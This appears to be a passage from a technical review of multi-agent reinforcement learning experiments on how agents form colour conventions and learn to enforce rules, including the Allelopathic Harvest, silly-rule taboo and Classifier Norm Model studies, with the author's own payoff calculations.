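The strength of a group's preference matters as well as its size. Köster and colleagues put 16 agents that preferred red, at the usual ratio of 2, with 8 that preferred green, and varied the strength of the green preference between runs. When it was very strong, the smaller group shifted the field towards green.

The inequality above gives an idea of how strong the taste would have to be. If both groups plant their favourites, red covers twice as many sites as green, and an agent that prefers green has reason to keep planting it only if its taste ratio is above $2^3 = 8$. An agent with a taste that strong may well be an absolute loser in a red field. In these runs, then, the minority that would have lost most from the majority's colour did not accept it. It had a strong reason to keep planting green, and the majority had a much weaker reason to replant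 those sites.

Köster and colleagues had also expected that a few enthusiasts would help a group by planting first and drawing the others in. They tested this six times, each time with three groups of eight agents. In two of the groups, every member got a reward of 3 for its favourite berry. In the third, the members' rewards ranged from 2 to 5 and averaged 3. Contrary to the prediction, the groups with identical tastes did better.

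A possible reason is that the less enthusiastic members give up early. By the same inequality, an agent with a taste ratio of 2 does better planting a rival colour once that colour is 26 per cent ahead, whereas an agent with a ratio of 5 can hold out until the lead is 71 per cent. The mixed group therefore loses its weakest supporters while the contest is still close. This explanation is untested, and there were only six runs.

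The brightness of the berries influenced the outcome, although it had no connection with rewards. Köster and colleagues made one colour of berry brighter on the screen than the others in four groups of six agents, and the bright colour became the common one. They connect this with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that people choose because it stands out when they cannot communicate. The cause is simpler in these agents. A network that adds up pixel values responds more strongly to bright pixels, so all the agents start with a slight bias in the same direction.

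That slight bias is enough to break the deadlock between equal groups. It also means we cannot infer that the colour a group settled on suited its members, or that any of them fought for it. To keep this effect out of their other experiments, Köster and colleagues chose colours of equal total brightness or balanced them in other ways.

### Why agents agreed more without the beam

Groups trained without the zapping beam, and so without a way to punish, settled more thoroughly on one colour than groups trained with it. This suggests that punishment did not help groups reach a convention.

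Köster and colleagues measured this with the *entropy* of the colours, a number that is high when the field is evenly mixed and zero when it has only one colour:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of sites with colour $k$. Five equal colours give about 1.61. Averaged over several independent runs, entropy was lower without the beam than with it. In another variant they put up walls that divided the field into four quarters, connected only in the middle. Agents there had less room to get out of one another's way and had to compete for the berries nearby, and they zapped more.

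The beam in this version of the game removes its target for 200 steps, which is also how long the shooter must wait before firing again. Twelve accurate shooters could therefore in principle keep the other twelve agents out for almost an entire episode. This would hurt the group, which needs every agent to help replant the field.

Zapping another agent removes a competitor. At a discount factor of 0.99, the 200 steps of the competitor's absence carry about 87 per cent of the weight the shooter gives to future rewards. The shooter gains about as much whether the target has been planting the right colour, the wrong one or nothing. An agent can therefore learn to zap without learning to tell a helpful neighbour from an unhelpful one, and a target that gets zapped whatever it plants learns nothing about what to plant.

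The amounts of zapping fit this explanation. Agents in the yellow field, where food was plentiful, did not zap at all. Those that started with five colours did, most often when their tastes differed and food was scarcest. But the zap counts don't show what the targets had just planted. Some agents may have aimed at neighbours that wore a rival colour, which would not be visible in the totals.

In an earlier game, disabling a similar beam had the opposite effect. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained twelve agents to gather apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back once an area is bare. A hit from the beam removed the target for 25 steps. At first the agents found no use for the beam and stopped firing it. They became so good at gathering that after about 900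 episodes they were stripping the field, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Then they learned to zap rivals to get at the last apples. Zapping spread, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. With the beam disabled, the agents used up the apples much faster.

In Perolat and colleagues' game, the apples recovered because some gatherers were out of the game at any given moment. The agents were not punishing greed. Removing agents helps when there are too many gatherers, but it hurts in Allelopathic Harvest, where the group is short of planters. Both effects come from the agents' absence, and neither result shows much about punishment as a way of telling others what not to do.

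Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to just one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small territory and collected more apples than they did. A private patch like this would make it worthwhile for an agent in Allelopathic Harvest to break a convention alone. Inequality also rose on maps whose layout made it easier to keep others out. The beam can therefore help a dissenter as well as restrain one, and removing it from a group removes both effects.

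### What more selective punishment could do

Punishment can work quite differently when agents direct it at particular behaviour. Helbing and colleagues studied this in the same model of matching and copying, but with a stronger taste, so that $B$ is larger than $A$. Without punishment, agents then do what they prefer and no common behaviour emerges. Helbing and colleagues compared two rules for whom an agent punishes. Under the first, it punishes anyone who behaves differently from itself, even if it would prefer to behave that way too. Under the second, it punishes anyone whose behaviour goes against the punisher's own taste, even if the punisher is behaving the same way.

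Punishing different behaviour was far more effective. Let $s$ be the share of agents that behave as a given agent prefers, $C$ the cost of punishing and $F$ the fine. The agent gives up its favourite when

$$B < (1 - 2s)(A + C + F)$$

Punishment thus has the same effect as a larger reward for matching others. With $A = 1$ and $B = 1.2$, a minority of 20 per cent starts to conform only when the cost and the fine together exceed 1, and a minority of 40 per cent only when they exceed 5. As more agents conform, $s$ falls and the pressure on the rest increases.

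When agents punish according to their own tastes, punishment does not gain momentum in this way. If 60 per cent of agents prefer one behaviour and 40 per cent prefer the other, every agent faces fines from one camp whatever it does. A member of the minority that switches to the majority's behaviour avoids the larger camp's fines but faces the smaller camp's, which continue however many agents have switched. In the simulations with this split, punishment by taste failed to produce a common behaviour.

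Köster and colleagues' agents zap others when it gets them more berries, so they do not reliably target agents that plant the wrong colour. The experiment shows that being able to harm others does not by itself help agents reach a convention and can hinder them, but it leaves open what a group could do by zapping agents that plant the wrong colour. Helbing and colleagues built punishment into their agents, so their model cannot show how self-interested learners would begin to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues later gave agents a reason to zap in line with what they had learned about the group's norm.

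The comparison without the beam also concerns only how a convention forms. The agents never had the beam during training, so the experiment didn't remove punishment from a group that had already settled on a colour. The yellow field is better evidence on whether punishment keeps a convention in place, and there the agents kept their convention without punishment.

### Habit and a changing population

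If a convention is stored in the agents' networks, it may persist after the group it suited has changed. To test how quickly agents adapt, Köster and colleagues trained twelve networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. For each episode they drew a new set of 24 players at random from the twelve, so the same network could control several players. By chance, some episodes would include unusually many players that preferred blue, and the group would have done well to settle on blue for that episode.

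The agents seem to have learned one convention, suited to the mix of tastes over many episodes, and followed it regardless of who was present. Köster and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents learned without planning, since an agent that could reason about its companions would adjust to them. Such a group would presumably keep planting red for some time after most of the agents that prefer red had left, until enough bad harvests had changed the networks.

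The test is fairly weak, however. An episode has on average ten agents that prefer red and six that prefer blue, and blue's supporters outnumber red's in only about one episode in eight. Red is therefore usually the right choice, and agents gain little from learning the exceptions. They also cannot see one another's tastes and would have to infer them from the colours that a few neighbours within view had planted. Even a capable planner might decide that this was not worth the effort.

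In their own model, Helbing and colleagues let a norm establish itself with the help of punishment that grows stronger as more neighbours conform, then cut the maximum payoff that agents give up to punish to a quarter of its previous level. Support for the norm declined only gradually, which looks like persistence through habit, but the remaining punishment was still substantial. Doing what one prefers was worth 1.1 in that simulation and the fine was now 0.75, so a lone dissenter kept 0.35 when fined, but would have earned 1 by conforming. Conforming would have been better even if its neighbours fined it only half the time. The simulation therefore does not show that the norm would have lasted if punishment had ended.

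## Learning to enforce a rule that is given, including a pointless one

Agents in Allelopathic Harvest have little reason to aim the beam at neighbours that plant the wrong colour. In a separate set of experiments, the experimenters set the rules in advance, made rule-breakers visible to the other agents and rewarded agents for hitting them. Köster and colleagues first described this work in a 2020 preprint on silly rules, then published a revised version in PNAS as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022). They found that groups did better for part of their training if they also had a pointless rule to enforce.

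### A slow poison

For each episode of 1,000 steps, the experimenters pick eight agents at random from a population of twelve independent learners. Berries come in 24 colours and grow back so quickly that the agents don't have to compete for food. A berry is worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, and from 100 steps after an agent eats one, every berry it eats is worth only 1 point. Agents can't see whether they or others are poisoned.

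Suppose, for illustration, that an agent eats one berry every ten steps. If it eats a pink berry at the start, it loses 3 points on each of the roughly 90 berries it eats after the poison acts, or about 270 points. With the experimenters' discount factor of 0.99, this future loss is equivalent to about 11 points at the moment of eating. The berry is worth only 4 points, so even an agent that discounts future rewards would do better not to eat it.

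The agents therefore had enough reason to avoid pink berries, but had trouble discovering it. This is an example of the *credit assignment problem*, in which an agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused a later gain or loss. By the time the poison acts, an agent has eaten plenty of other berries. Under the published rules, a second pink berry also seems to do no further harm, so most of the pink berries an agent eats in an episode are as good for it as any other berries.

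The training method probably made this harder. The networks learned from stretches of 100 steps, the same length as the poison's delay, so an agent would normally eat a pink berry in one stretch and see the first sign of its effect in a later one. It could connect the two only indirectly, through its estimate of future rewards at the end of a stretch.

Köster and colleagues trained five populations of agents without any rules. The agents did not learn to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall.

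### Marks, fines and three sets of rules

In the other populations, when an agent eats a forbidden, or *taboo*, berry, the other agents immediately see it change colour, but it cannot see its own mark. A visible mark would make the credit assignment problem trivial, because the agent would see at once which berry had caused it, according to *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), a manuscript from between the preprint and the PNAS paper.

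The experimenters compared three conditions.

| Condition | Berries that mark the eater | Populations |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | 5 |
| Important rule | Poisonous pink berries | 15 |
| Silly rule | Poisonous pink berries and one harmless colour | 15 |

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) coined the term "silly rule" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* for a rule that brings nobody a direct material benefit when others follow it. Their usual example is a dress code, and they stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. Among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although neither practice seems to make the arrows work better. The others mock the one man who makes his arrows differently.

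Any agent can fire a beam at a neighbour. If the beam hits, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35, but the shooter also receives 35 points if the target carries a mark.

| Target | Shooter | Target's loss | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The shooter gains exactly what the target loses, like a fine that the enforcer keeps. The hit also removes the mark, so nobody can collect twice for the same offence. Köster and colleagues compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare acts unlawful but no public force existed to punish them. Ordinary citizens could take an outlaw's property without consequences.

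### When punishing pays

The payoffs determine how accurate an enforcer has to be. The calculations here follow from the published rules and do not appear in the papers. Let $p$ be the share of an agent's hits that land on marked agents, and $c$ the value of the berries it gives up while chasing and aiming. An average hit is profitable if

$$15p - 20(1-p) - c > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{20 + c}{35}$$

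If aiming takes no time, the agent gains points from hitting others only when more than 57 per cent of its hits land on marked targets. The threshold rises to 69 per cent if the agent gives up one berry, worth 4 points, for each hit, and to 80 per cent if it gives up two. If it gives up four, it cannot gain points even when every hit lands on a marked target.

A poisoned agent gives up fewer points than a healthy one when it punishes, because its berries are worth only 1 point each. Missing four berries is no worse for it than missing one is for a healthy agent, so it can still profit from a chase that a healthy agent should abandon. Enforcement is therefore most attractive when many agents are poisoned, which is also when the group most needs it.

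An agent that passes up a taboo berry loses at most 4 points, and less if another berry is close by. If it eats the berry and is punished, it loses 35. It should leave the berry alone once the chance of punishment is above 4/35, or about 11 per cent. Enforcers who miss most violations can still deter agents from eating the berry, provided the agents have learned that the berry is what provokes the punishment.

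The threat of punishment works only on unmarked agents, because a marked agent appears to face no extra penalty for eating another taboo berry before somebody hits it. In the silly rule condition, this creates a small perverse incentive, since an agent marked for eating a harmless berry can then eat a pink one without further risk of punishment. If enforcers act quickly, agents do not stay marked for long and the problem largely disappears.

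### Accurate punishment first, compliance later

The populations with rules acquired these skills in a regular order. First they hit unmarked agents less often, which raised the group's total reward. The populations without rules learned this fastest, because hits never earn a reward there. Next, the populations with rules hit marked agents much more often as they got better at finding and chasing them. They ate fewer taboo berries only after that, and hits on marked agents then declined because there were fewer to hit.

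Köster and colleagues use the number of taboo berries eaten to judge whether agents were learning to obey, because it falls only if agents change what they eat. The time agents spent marked fell steadily during training, but it isn't enough evidence alone because it would also fall if agents broke the rule as often as before and enforcers caught them sooner.

Agents learn to comply later than they learn to enforce, because unskilled enforcement teaches them little. If punishment comes long after the offence, or not at all, an agent faces nearly the same credit assignment problem as with the poison. Once the others punish promptly and reliably, the agent loses 35 points soon after eating a pink berry and can connect the two. It learns to avoid pink berries without having to discover that they are poisonous.

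According to Köster and colleagues, the extra rule helps because it gives enforcers more practice. All marked agents look the same, and hitting one takes the same skills whichever berry it has eaten. If agents ate at random from 24 equally common colours, an unmarked agent would break a single taboo after 24 berries on average but one of two taboos after only 12, so a second taboo would create new targets about twice as fast. Compliance does not transfer between taboos, because an agent that has learned to avoid pink berries still has to learn separately to avoid the harmless colour.

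Early in training, agents with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and punished one another more often than agents with one taboo. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though they had twice as many kinds to avoid, and spent less time poisoned.

This explanation does not depend on the second rule being pointless. A second useful rule should provide the same practice and a benefit of its own. The 2021 manuscript still argues for silly rules, on the grounds that a group needs some insight into what causes harm to add a useful rule but can invent a pointless one at any time.

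### How large the benefit was and how long it lasted

A group with less poisoning can still be worse off, because agents could avoid poison by standing still and every punishment reduces the group's total reward by at least 20 points. Köster and colleagues therefore compared total reward, including the points lost to punishment. After the initial learning, it was higher in both conditions with rules than in the condition without them.

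The paper compares one taboo with two by dividing training into ten equal stages of about 100 million steps each. Populations with two taboos earned a significantly higher total reward than those with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth stages. The last column, which does not come from the paper, estimates how often a randomly chosen population with two taboos would earn more than a randomly chosen population with one, assuming that rewards follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions.

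| Stage | Test statistic, t(28) | p | Difference in standard deviations (own calculation) | Chance that two taboos win (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 | 1.4 | 85% |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 | 1.2 | 80% |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 | 0.9 | 73% |

These differences are large by the usual standards of behavioural research. Those at the fourth and fifth stages remain significant after correction for ten tests, but the one at the sixth does not. The preprint and the 2021 manuscript give the same test statistics but call these stages the third, fourth and fifth, probably because the earlier versions counted from zero.

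The benefit to total reward appeared only in the middle of training, although agents with two taboos continued to avoid poison better. The 2021 manuscript suggests two reasons. The extra rule lowers the group's reward without doing anything useful in itself, and agents may avoid poison in crude ways, such as moving more slowly. Groups with one taboo also eventually learned to enforce it, after which extra practice helped less.

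### Testing the practice explanation

If practice is what matters, populations that punish more at first should be poisoned less later. To test this, Köster and colleagues compared punishment in the first fifth of training with time spent poisoned in the second fifth. They then repeated the comparison with individual agents, taking copies from 20 points in training and putting each in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. The copies did not learn during the test. The experimenters measured how many steps each copy took to eat the berry or hit the other agent, up to a limit of 30.

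| Comparison between early punishment and later poisoning | One taboo | Two taboos |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups: hits, then time spent poisoned | −0.79 (p = 0.0004) | −0.39 (p = 0.15) |
| Single agents: speed in hitting a marked agent, then approach to pink berries | −0.86 (p < 0.0001) | −0.46 (p = 0.085) |

A correlation of −1 would mean that populations with more early punishment always had less poisoning later, along a perfectly straight line. The relationship is strong with one taboo, but with two it points the same way and could be due to chance. Köster and colleagues note that all the populations with two taboos punished a lot and were rarely poisoned, which leaves little variation to correlate. The correlation would also be weaker if practice stopped helping beyond a certain amount.

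The tests in the empty room show that the agents had learned specific responses. They moved toward marked agents and avoided taboo berries even with nobody around to punish them, and those trained with two taboos did both more strongly. But the tests do not fully settle whether punishing more at the beginning led populations to avoid poison sooner. Some populations may learn everything faster because of lucky starting networks, which would explain both behaviors.

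The comparison between the conditions avoids this problem because the experimenters chose which populations had the second taboo. But the second taboo also doubles the number of forbidden colours, and agents that lose points more often may become more careful overall. Experimenters could separate this effect from the effect of practice at enforcing by first training the enforcers against scripted rule-breakers, then placing them in groups with only one taboo. If practice explains the faster learning, these groups should learn to avoid pink berries as quickly as groups with two taboos.

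### Relapses and harder versions of the game

The preprint reports another benefit of the extra rule that the PNAS paper leaves out. Groups with only the important rule sometimes relapsed into punishing marked and unmarked agents indiscriminately, and groups with the extra rule did not. Such relapses greatly reduce the group's score, since each hit on an unmarked agent loses the group 55 points, almost as many as three hits on marked agents.

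The groups with two taboos may have been protected from the relapse because they had learned to tell marked from unmarked agents more thoroughly while rule-breaking was still common. Practice at the time of the relapse can hardly explain it, since late in training these groups broke fewer rules in total than the others and so had fewer targets to punish. When a group obeys its rules almost perfectly, its enforcers get hardly any reward for keeping up the skill, which could make enforcement fragile once it has succeeded.

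Köster and colleagues also varied the game itself in 2020. The second taboo improved total reward more in larger groups, with more types of berry and with a longer delay before the poison acted, although the benefit did not always rise steadily from one setting to the next. They suggest that in a crowded world an enforcer is closer to the nearest marked agent and sees more offences and punishments. More berry types and a longer delay make the poison harder to identify from experience, so an agent depends more on being punished by others. The PNAS paper does not include these variations and warns that results from populations of twelve may not carry over to larger ones.

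### Pointless rules as a sign that others will enforce

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier explained pointless rules differently. In their model, nobody has to learn how to punish. Members know all the rules, and each either always punishes or never does. They do not know how many of the others are punishers, and pointless rules help them find out.

In each of the model's interactions, one randomly chosen group member is the potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider then obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when it does not. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses anything. Punishers lose a small amount, $c$, by signaling to the others that they will punish. Before each interaction, a member can leave the group for good and receive 0 from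 then on.

Let $\theta$ be the share of punishers. Leaving aside the cost of signalling, a victim under an important rule can expect to gain

$$\theta \cdot 1 + (1-\theta)\cdot(-1) = 2\theta - 1$$

so the group is worth belonging to only if more than half its members are punishers. A member estimates $\theta$ from the bystanders it has seen. If it begins with a belief equivalent to having seen $\alpha$ punishers and $\beta$ non-punishers, its estimate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and it adds one to the relevant count after each interaction.

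A silly rule lets a member watch a bystander without risking anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the share of interactions that concern silly rules the *density*, $d$. Silly interactions come on top of the important ones and do not replace them. To keep them from pushing important interactions further into the future, the model adjusts the discount factor:

$$\gamma_d = 1 - (1-d)(1-\gamma)$$

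For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and nine out of ten interactions are silly, the adjusted factor is 0.99. Ten interactions then reduce the weight of a reward by about as much as one did before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when signalling is free, a member's disadvantage from not knowing $\theta$ shrinks to zero as $d$ approaches 1, because the member can watch a great many bystanders before it has anything to lose.

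They then simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members at each setting, with signalling no longer free.

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Starting belief ($\alpha$ to $\beta$) | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60% | 30 to 20 | More groups shrink or collapse |
| Members lose confidence without good reason | 60% | 1.2 to 0.8 | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
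| Punishers really have become too few | 40% | 1.2 to 0.8 | Groups break up sooner, if signalling is cheap |

Both starting beliefs put the share of punishers at 60 per cent, but the second changes much more with new evidence. After meeting one bystander who does not punish, a member of the settled group lowers its estimate only to 59 per cent, while a member with the weaker belief lowers it to 40 per cent and has reason to think about leaving. Silly rules give this member more observations before the next important interaction. In the second situation, about three quarters of the groups with a density of 0.9 still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. In the third, members benefit from a quick break-up because the group now does them more harm than good.

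The loss from signalling must be small. If $c$ is 0.02, the density is 0.95 and a punisher loses $c$ in every interaction, it loses 0.4 for every important interaction. With 60 per cent punishers, its expected gain from that interaction is only 0.1, because it is the victim half of the time and gains 0.2 on average when it is, so it should leave the group. In the simulations with this value of $c$, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members.

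This explanation, known as *legibility*, is about members judging whether their group enforces its rules, while the later one is about enforcers learning how to do it. According to the 2021 manuscript, the agents in the berry game face a more basic task because they must first discover how marks and beams relate to rewards. The two explanations are compatible, and in both the benefit depends on members still having something to learn. A settled group that knows its enforcers, or a trained group that has mastered enforcement, still bears the burden of its pointless rules but gains little from them.

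### What a paid enforcer does not need

The berry game shows that self-interested agents can learn to enforce a rule, but only under favourable conditions. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the agents an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing, and that they did not show how punishment would arise without it. Without the 35 points for hitting a marked target, the shooter would lose 20 points on every hit, and an agent with no rivals for food would have nothing to gain by shooting.

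The game also has a predefined set of wrong acts and shows every offence in the same way. In most groups, a newcomer has to work out the rules from other people's reactions, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had to. This is difficult even for far more capable systems. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on arbitrary rules that a group enforced by refusing to share its answers, and found that agents without a component for inferring norms largely failed to learn the rules.

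The important rule differs from most social norms because it mainly protects the agent that follows it. A poisoned agent eats no less and takes nothing from the others, and food is plentiful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' earlier paper defines a rule as important if following it directly benefits somebody else. By that definition, both taboos in the berry game would count as silly. Agents here learn from punishment what is good for them. In Allelopathic Harvest, by contrast, a rule in favour of red berries would require some agents to give up a colour they like better.

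All agents in the taboo experiments get the same reward from every berry, so they each lose equally little from the ban on the harmless colour. If some agents got more from that colour than from any other, they would lose more from the ban, and the fine might no longer deter them. With a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the expected fine is 17.5 points, which is enough to deter an agent from eating a berry worth 4 or 8 points but not one worth 20.

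The experiments also don't show what would happen if punishment stopped, because each population trained under one set of rules throughout. Agents would probably go back to eating the harmless taboo berry, since only punishment makes it a bad choice. They might well go back to pink berries too, although avoiding them is in their own interest. Pink berries earn 4 points immediately, and the populations without rules never learned to connect them with the later loss. A rule could therefore depend on punishment even when everybody is better off following it.

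Rewarding enforcers could also keep an unpopular rule in place. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer joins a costly boycott only if the common rules suit her well enough, but in the berry game an agent earns 15 points for hitting a marked neighbour whether or not the rule suits it. Even an agent whose favourite berry was taboo would earn points by punishing others for eating it, and a group of only such agents could go on enforcing the ban.

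## Learning what the group punishes

In the taboo experiments, the environment marked every offender, so the agents never had to work out what counted as an offence. Vinitsky and colleagues removed this marking. They designed an agent, the *Classifier Norm Model* (CNM), which learns to predict what its group punishes and gets an internal reward for punishing the same things. They described it in a 2021 preprint and a 2023 journal article, and tested it mainly in their 16-agent version of Allelopathic Harvest.

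The agents don't share their rewards or networks, but they all receive information about who has zapped whom. Vinitsky and colleagues have in mind settings such as a road shared by self-driving cars from rival companies. The companies would not share their software or objectives, but every car could detect a horn, and human drivers could also honk to sanction the cars.

Training repeats the first four of these steps until the experimenters take the fifth:

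1. The agents play, and the environment records every chance to zap somebody and whether the agent took it.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier on this public record to predict zaps.
3. An agent that zaps somebody gets a small extra reward if its classifier predicted a zap, and a small penalty if it did not.
4. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the game's rewards and the extra ones combined.
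5. After a set number of steps, the experimenters stop the classifiers from learning, while the agents go on adjusting their behaviour.

### The public record

An agent has a *sanctioning opportunity* when its beam is ready and another agent is in range. Each entry in the record has the form $(i, j, c, z)$. Agent $i$ had the opportunity to zap agent $j$, the context $c$ is the image $i$ saw just before it acted, and $z$ is 1 if $i$ fired and 0 if not. Every agent receives all the entries, including those about encounters on the far side of the field.

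The record counts a zap as disapproval and the absence of a zap as approval. An agent that doesn't zap its neighbour because it is busy eating is therefore recorded as approving of that neighbour, and an agent that zaps a rival to get at a berry is recorded as disapproving.

A single image would usually reveal little about what an agent has been doing, but it is enough here because agents take on the colour they last planted and often turn grey when they eat. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate all over their face.

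### Predicting a zap

The classifier is a neural network, separate from the one that chooses actions. It takes a context $c$ and outputs a number $\Psi(c)$ between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum \big[\, z \ln \Psi(c) + (1-z)\ln(1-\Psi(c)) \,\big]$$

where the sum runs over $M$ entries in the record. The loss is small when the output is close to 1 for contexts that ended in a zap and close to 0 for the others.

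Zaps are much rarer than chances to zap. According to the preprint's appendix, the classifier learns from 32 zaps and 1,024 unused opportunities to zap in each batch of experience. To correct for the imbalance, training averages the loss over each set separately, which gives the two sets equal weight.

Equal weights change what a prediction means, although the paper does not discuss this. With them, the best possible classifier gives an output above 0.5 whenever zaps are more frequent in a context than they are overall. With an ordinary average, it would do so only if agents in that context were zapped more often than not. Suppose agents take 2 per cent of all their chances to zap, but 3 per cent when the neighbour is grey and 1 per cent when it is red. The classifier then predicts a zap for grey agents, even though agents pass up 97 per cent of their chances to zap them.

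A group of CNM agents will therefore almost always find something to punish, because anything that gets even slightly more zaps than average counts as disapproved of. The only exception would be if zaps were spread perfectly evenly.

### Rewarding agents for punishing alike

The extra reward is a *pseudoreward*, which the designer builds into the agent and the game itself does not pay:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent zaps and } \Psi(c) \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if the agent zaps and } \Psi(c) < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap} \end{cases}$$

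For Allelopathic Harvest, Vinitsky and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 0.4. Zapping a neighbour in line with the prediction therefore earns a fifth as much as eating an ordinary berry, which is worth 1, and a tenth as much as eating a favourite berry, which is worth 2. But berries come slowly. By the earlier arithmetic, an agent that prefers green earns about 0.023 per step in an all-red field, so one such zap is worth about nine steps of eating there, and about 20 steps in the untouched field. Agents gain from zapping nearby offenders, but not from long chases.

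The penalty discourages agents from zapping rivals just to compete for food, but doesn't rule it out. If the classifier predicts no zap, an agent gains from zapping a rival only if this raises its chance of getting an ordinary berry by more than 40 percentage points, or a favourite berry by more than 20.

The classifier's yes-or-no prediction is also an input to the network that chooses actions, so the agent can learn to shoot when the prediction is yes without having to learn by trial and error what an offender looks like. The agent learns by an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates future rewards to judge those choices. It tries to increase its discounted return, which includes both the game's own reward and the pseudoreward at each step.

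Agents earn no pseudoreward for obeying the norm, so an agent obeys only if it learns that it gets zapped less when it does. An agent also loses nothing by leaving the punishing to others.

### Freezing the classifier

Vinitsky and colleagues stop training the classifier partway through to avoid *catastrophic forgetting*. Once agents have learned to avoid a punished behaviour, the record no longer contains examples of it, and a classifier that keeps training may lose its ability to recognise that behaviour.

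The preprint gives two points for freezing the classifier in Allelopathic Harvest, 50 million steps in the main text and 100 million in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because it reports that the experimenters tried only 100 million for this game and chose 50 million for their second game. They chose the point by checking when an unfrozen classifier's *balanced accuracy* passed 90 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on zaps and on non-zaps, so a classifier that always predicts "no zap" scores 50 per cent.

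### A warning and a fine

In this version of the game, the first hit also leaves a mark on the frozen target. The target loses the 10 points only if a second hit lands within 50 steps, before the mark fades.

In an all-red field, an agent that prefers green misses about 0.6 points' worth of berries during the 25-step freeze from the first hit. It loses roughly 18 times as much from the second hit. The target can't move for the first half of the period when a second hit would bring the fine, so it is easy to hit again.

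Punishment therefore deters mainly when two hits land on the same agent in quick succession, which is more likely if neighbours agree on whom to zap. With a shared classification, the same number of zaps can impose a much larger penalty for an offence. Two approved hits earn the enforcers a combined 0.4, while the target loses more than 10.

The mark may have given the classifiers a shortcut. Other agents are likely to zap a marked, motionless agent whatever it has planted, so a classifier could become quite accurate by predicting zaps for marked agents, without learning anything about colours.

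### Higher returns with the same amount of zapping

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest with 20 random seeds and compared CNM agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without the pseudoreward. With CNM, the monoculture fraction rose above 50 per cent on average. The group's total reward, which counts points lost to fines but not pseudorewards, also rose. Results varied widely between runs.

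The total number of zaps did not visibly change, so Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the agents must have gained from using the beam differently. This is plausible, but they count zaps rather than fines, and the same number of zaps can produce many fines or few. The higher monoculture fraction does suggest that at least part of the gain came from better harvests.

A field that is half one colour is still far from a full convention. The table below gives the results of the earlier payoff calculation, with equal sharing, for fields where red is the most common colour and the rest is split evenly between green and blue.

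| Share of the field that is red | Reward per 1,000 steps, agent that prefers red (own calculation) | Reward per 1,000 steps, agent that prefers green (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| One third (untouched field) | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 14 | 10 |
| 60% | 18 | 11 |
| 75% | 27 | 14 |
| 100% | 46 | 23 |

When red covers half the field, an agent that prefers green earns no more than it would if nobody had planted anything. The collective return is about a fifth higher, but all of the gain goes to the agents that prefer red. One fine per 1,000 steps would leave an agent that prefers green with almost nothing. So a higher collective return does not show that agents whose preferred color lost were better off, and the preprint does not report returns separately by preferred color.

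The average over 20 runs probably mixes nearly complete monocultures with groups that barely moved toward one, so the 50 per cent row may resemble few of the individual runs. In runs close to a full monoculture, the losers would have gained too, as long as they were not fined much more often than before.

### How early accidents grow

Early in training, agents move and fire more or less at random. By chance, they may zap grey agents slightly more often than blue ones. All sixteen classifiers learn from the same record, so they all begin to predict zaps for grey agents. Every agent now earns 0.2 for zapping a grey neighbour and loses 0.4 for zapping a blue one. The record becomes more one-sided, the predictions become more accurate, and agents that stay blue get zapped less. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

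The researchers suggest that the classifiers first pick up a simple pattern by accident, and it need not involve planting. It could be zapping agents of a certain colour, or zapping any agent that might compete for a visible berry. The second would make a poor norm because it punishes agents for standing near food.

To see whether the zapping taught agents to plant the leading colour, Vinitsky and colleagues estimated how likely an agent of each colour was to get zapped and compared the logarithms of these chances. They call the two comparisons *teaching signals*:

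$$\text{signal 1} = \ln p(\text{zapped} \mid \text{grey}) - \ln p(\text{zapped} \mid \text{leading colour})$$

$$\text{signal 2} = \ln p(\text{zapped} \mid \text{second colour}) - \ln p(\text{zapped} \mid \text{leading colour})$$

A signal of 0 means agents zap both kinds of agent equally often, and 0.7 means they zap the dissenter or idler about twice as often. Signal 1 concerns the free-rider problem, because grey agents have usually not planted for a while. Signal 2 concerns the start-up problem, because it gives agents a reason to back the leading colour rather than its closest rival. According to Vinitsky and colleagues, CNM made agents more likely to be punished for departing from the group's equilibrium.

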